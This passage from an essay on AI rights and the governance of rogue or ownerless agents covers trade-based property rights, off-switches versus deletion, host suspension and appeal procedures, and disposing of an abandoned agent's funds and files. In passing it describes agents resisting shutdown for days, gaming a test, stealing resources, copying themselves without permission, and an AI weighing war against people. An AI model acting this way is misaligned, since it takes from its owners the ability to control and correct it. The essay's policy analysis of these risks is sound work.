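The result depends on how long the AI expects trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple model, but note that discounting future gains would generally mean more trades are needed. But if each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total is only 3,000 points, and no number of further trades will raise it to 5,000. To exceed 5,000, the chance has to be below 0.06 per cent, which for an AI that trades once a day means a risk of shutdown below about 20 per cent a year. The payoffs are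 only illustrative, but an AI that expects its owner to replace it soon has much less reason to cooperate.

### Which agents the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein do not apply their model to current AI systems, which they consider too weak to seriously contend with people because people can switch them off. The incidents of July 2026 show that switching an agent off can take days, but the organisations did regain control. Property rights would also have offered those agents little. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and a bank account would not have helped.

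An agent that has already stolen resources is a harder case, because if it comes forward, the rightful owner can demand them back. If the law let the agent keep them, other agents would have a reason to steal first and register later. A lawful route would therefore have to be open to agents before they steal, and afterwards only to those that return everything. Even then, the host would have to work out whether the agent accepting the offer was the thief or one of its copies.

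If the principal is known, the agent has little need for rights. The principal can approve the contract, pay for the server or order the agent to stop. Either an account in the principal's name or an A-corp would be enough.

However, an A-corp would not give an AI the security that Salib and Goldstein's argument requires, because the human owner could take out all the money and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's money on the AI's own goals.

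Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or have comprehensive privacy. Their proposal would therefore not protect an agent that copied itself to a new server without permission.

### Objections to AI rights

The most direct worry is that an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that war would still destroy resources. If a conflict destroyed 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent on average. Both would do better to divide the resources peacefully. Salib and Goldstein would also let an AI keep its rights only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous.

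Salib and Goldstein concede that this reasoning fails for an AI powerful enough to defeat people with almost no losses. It also fails if people have nothing left to sell. They expect trade to continue even after people are no longer better than AI at any task, because an AI might still pay people to maintain its servers while it did more valuable work. This argument holds only while the AI's time is limited.

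Others object to AI rights more generally. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark worry that rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system.

Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch, which destroys the system. An off-switch suspends it and saves its weights and current state so that someone can restart it later. They argue that US law could require an off-switch even for an AI with a fundamental right to continued existence, because the law already allows quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. Regular safety reviews would determine whether the suspension should continue. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

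They see no such problem for companies, because a state can dissolve a company it created. But they doubt that company-style rights are enough when an AI's existence is at stake, and suggest that only rights the state cannot revoke would reliably secure cooperation. They do not seek such rights for current systems, which they think do not qualify.

Their distinction between deletion and suspension also helps with the problem of short-lived trade. Deletion ends an AI's future earnings, whereas suspension only delays them, so an AI that trusted people to restart it would have less reason to attack. For that trust, it would need some evidence that suspended systems are restarted.

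### When the provider refuses the wrong customer

Today's agents have no right to continued existence, but suspending them is still better for their principals than deleting them, because a host can reverse a mistaken suspension.

US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how carefully a government must proceed before it takes something away from someone. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much further checks would help and how burdensome they would be. The test does not bind private companies, but a host could use it as a guide. A shop's live website deserves a warning and a short deadline before suspension, unless it is harming someone, but the host could suspend a new, empty server without either.

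A wrongly refused principal should get notice through a contact address that the agent does not control. The notice should name the account, the rule and the appeal deadline, along with any reasons the law requires. A staff member who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, within a day or two if a business has stopped working. EU law already requires larger online platforms to accept free appeals for six months after a decision and forbids them to decide those appeals by software alone, but these rules do not cover ordinary web hosts.

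The host should meanwhile stop the machine and keep the disk. Thirty days would be a sensible minimum for keeping it, since the EU's Data Act gives cloud customers at least that long to retrieve their data when they change provider. The host should keep the disk longer if an appeal is still open, and let the principal download ordinary business files as soon as they prove who they are.

If the appeal succeeds, the host should restore the account, refund the lost time and send a correction to every company it shared the accusation with. Otherwise the principal may win the appeal and still be refused by other hosts.

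Appeals cannot make up for a poor detector. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 9,999 legitimate customers. If the host refused them all and a tenth appealed, staff who spent 20 minutes on each case would need about 330 hours, and the roughly 9,000 customers who did not appeal would still have no account. An unauthorised agent can also appeal, with forged documents if necessary, so the host should restore full access only to someone whose identity it has checked.

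### What happens to an ownerless agent's money and files

Suppose a start-up paid €480 for a year's hosting and closed after five months. Its customer-service agent is still running, and €280 of the payment is unused. The host should first write to the company's last known contacts and any liquidator. If nobody replies, it should suspend the agent and put a notice on the website for customers who still rely on the agent.

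| What the host finds | What to do first | What to do later |
|---|---|---|
| Unused balance or earnings | Freeze it | Pay it to whoever is legally entitled to it |
| Customers' files | Keep a copy offline | Return them on proof of ownership, then delete the copy |
| Other people's passwords and keys | Warn the companies that issued them | Delete them once they no longer work and no investigator needs them |
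| The agent's instructions and notes, and any model weights | Stop the program and keep a copy offline | Hand them to a lawful successor, or delete them |

US states' unclaimed-property laws cover balances that no liquidator or heir claims. The business hands the dormant funds to the state, often after three to five years, and the owner can still claim them from the state. If customers and fraud victims both claim the balance, a court should decide between them.

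Deleting the agent's files immediately would destroy evidence. Storing its instructions and notes costs almost nothing, and a terabyte of model weights would cost about $23 a month at 2.3 cents a gigabyte. But the files may contain strangers' personal data, and anyone who obtained them could restart the agent. The host should therefore encrypt its copy, restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it. If the liquidator sells the business before then, the buyer can recover the agent by taking responsibility for it as its new principal.
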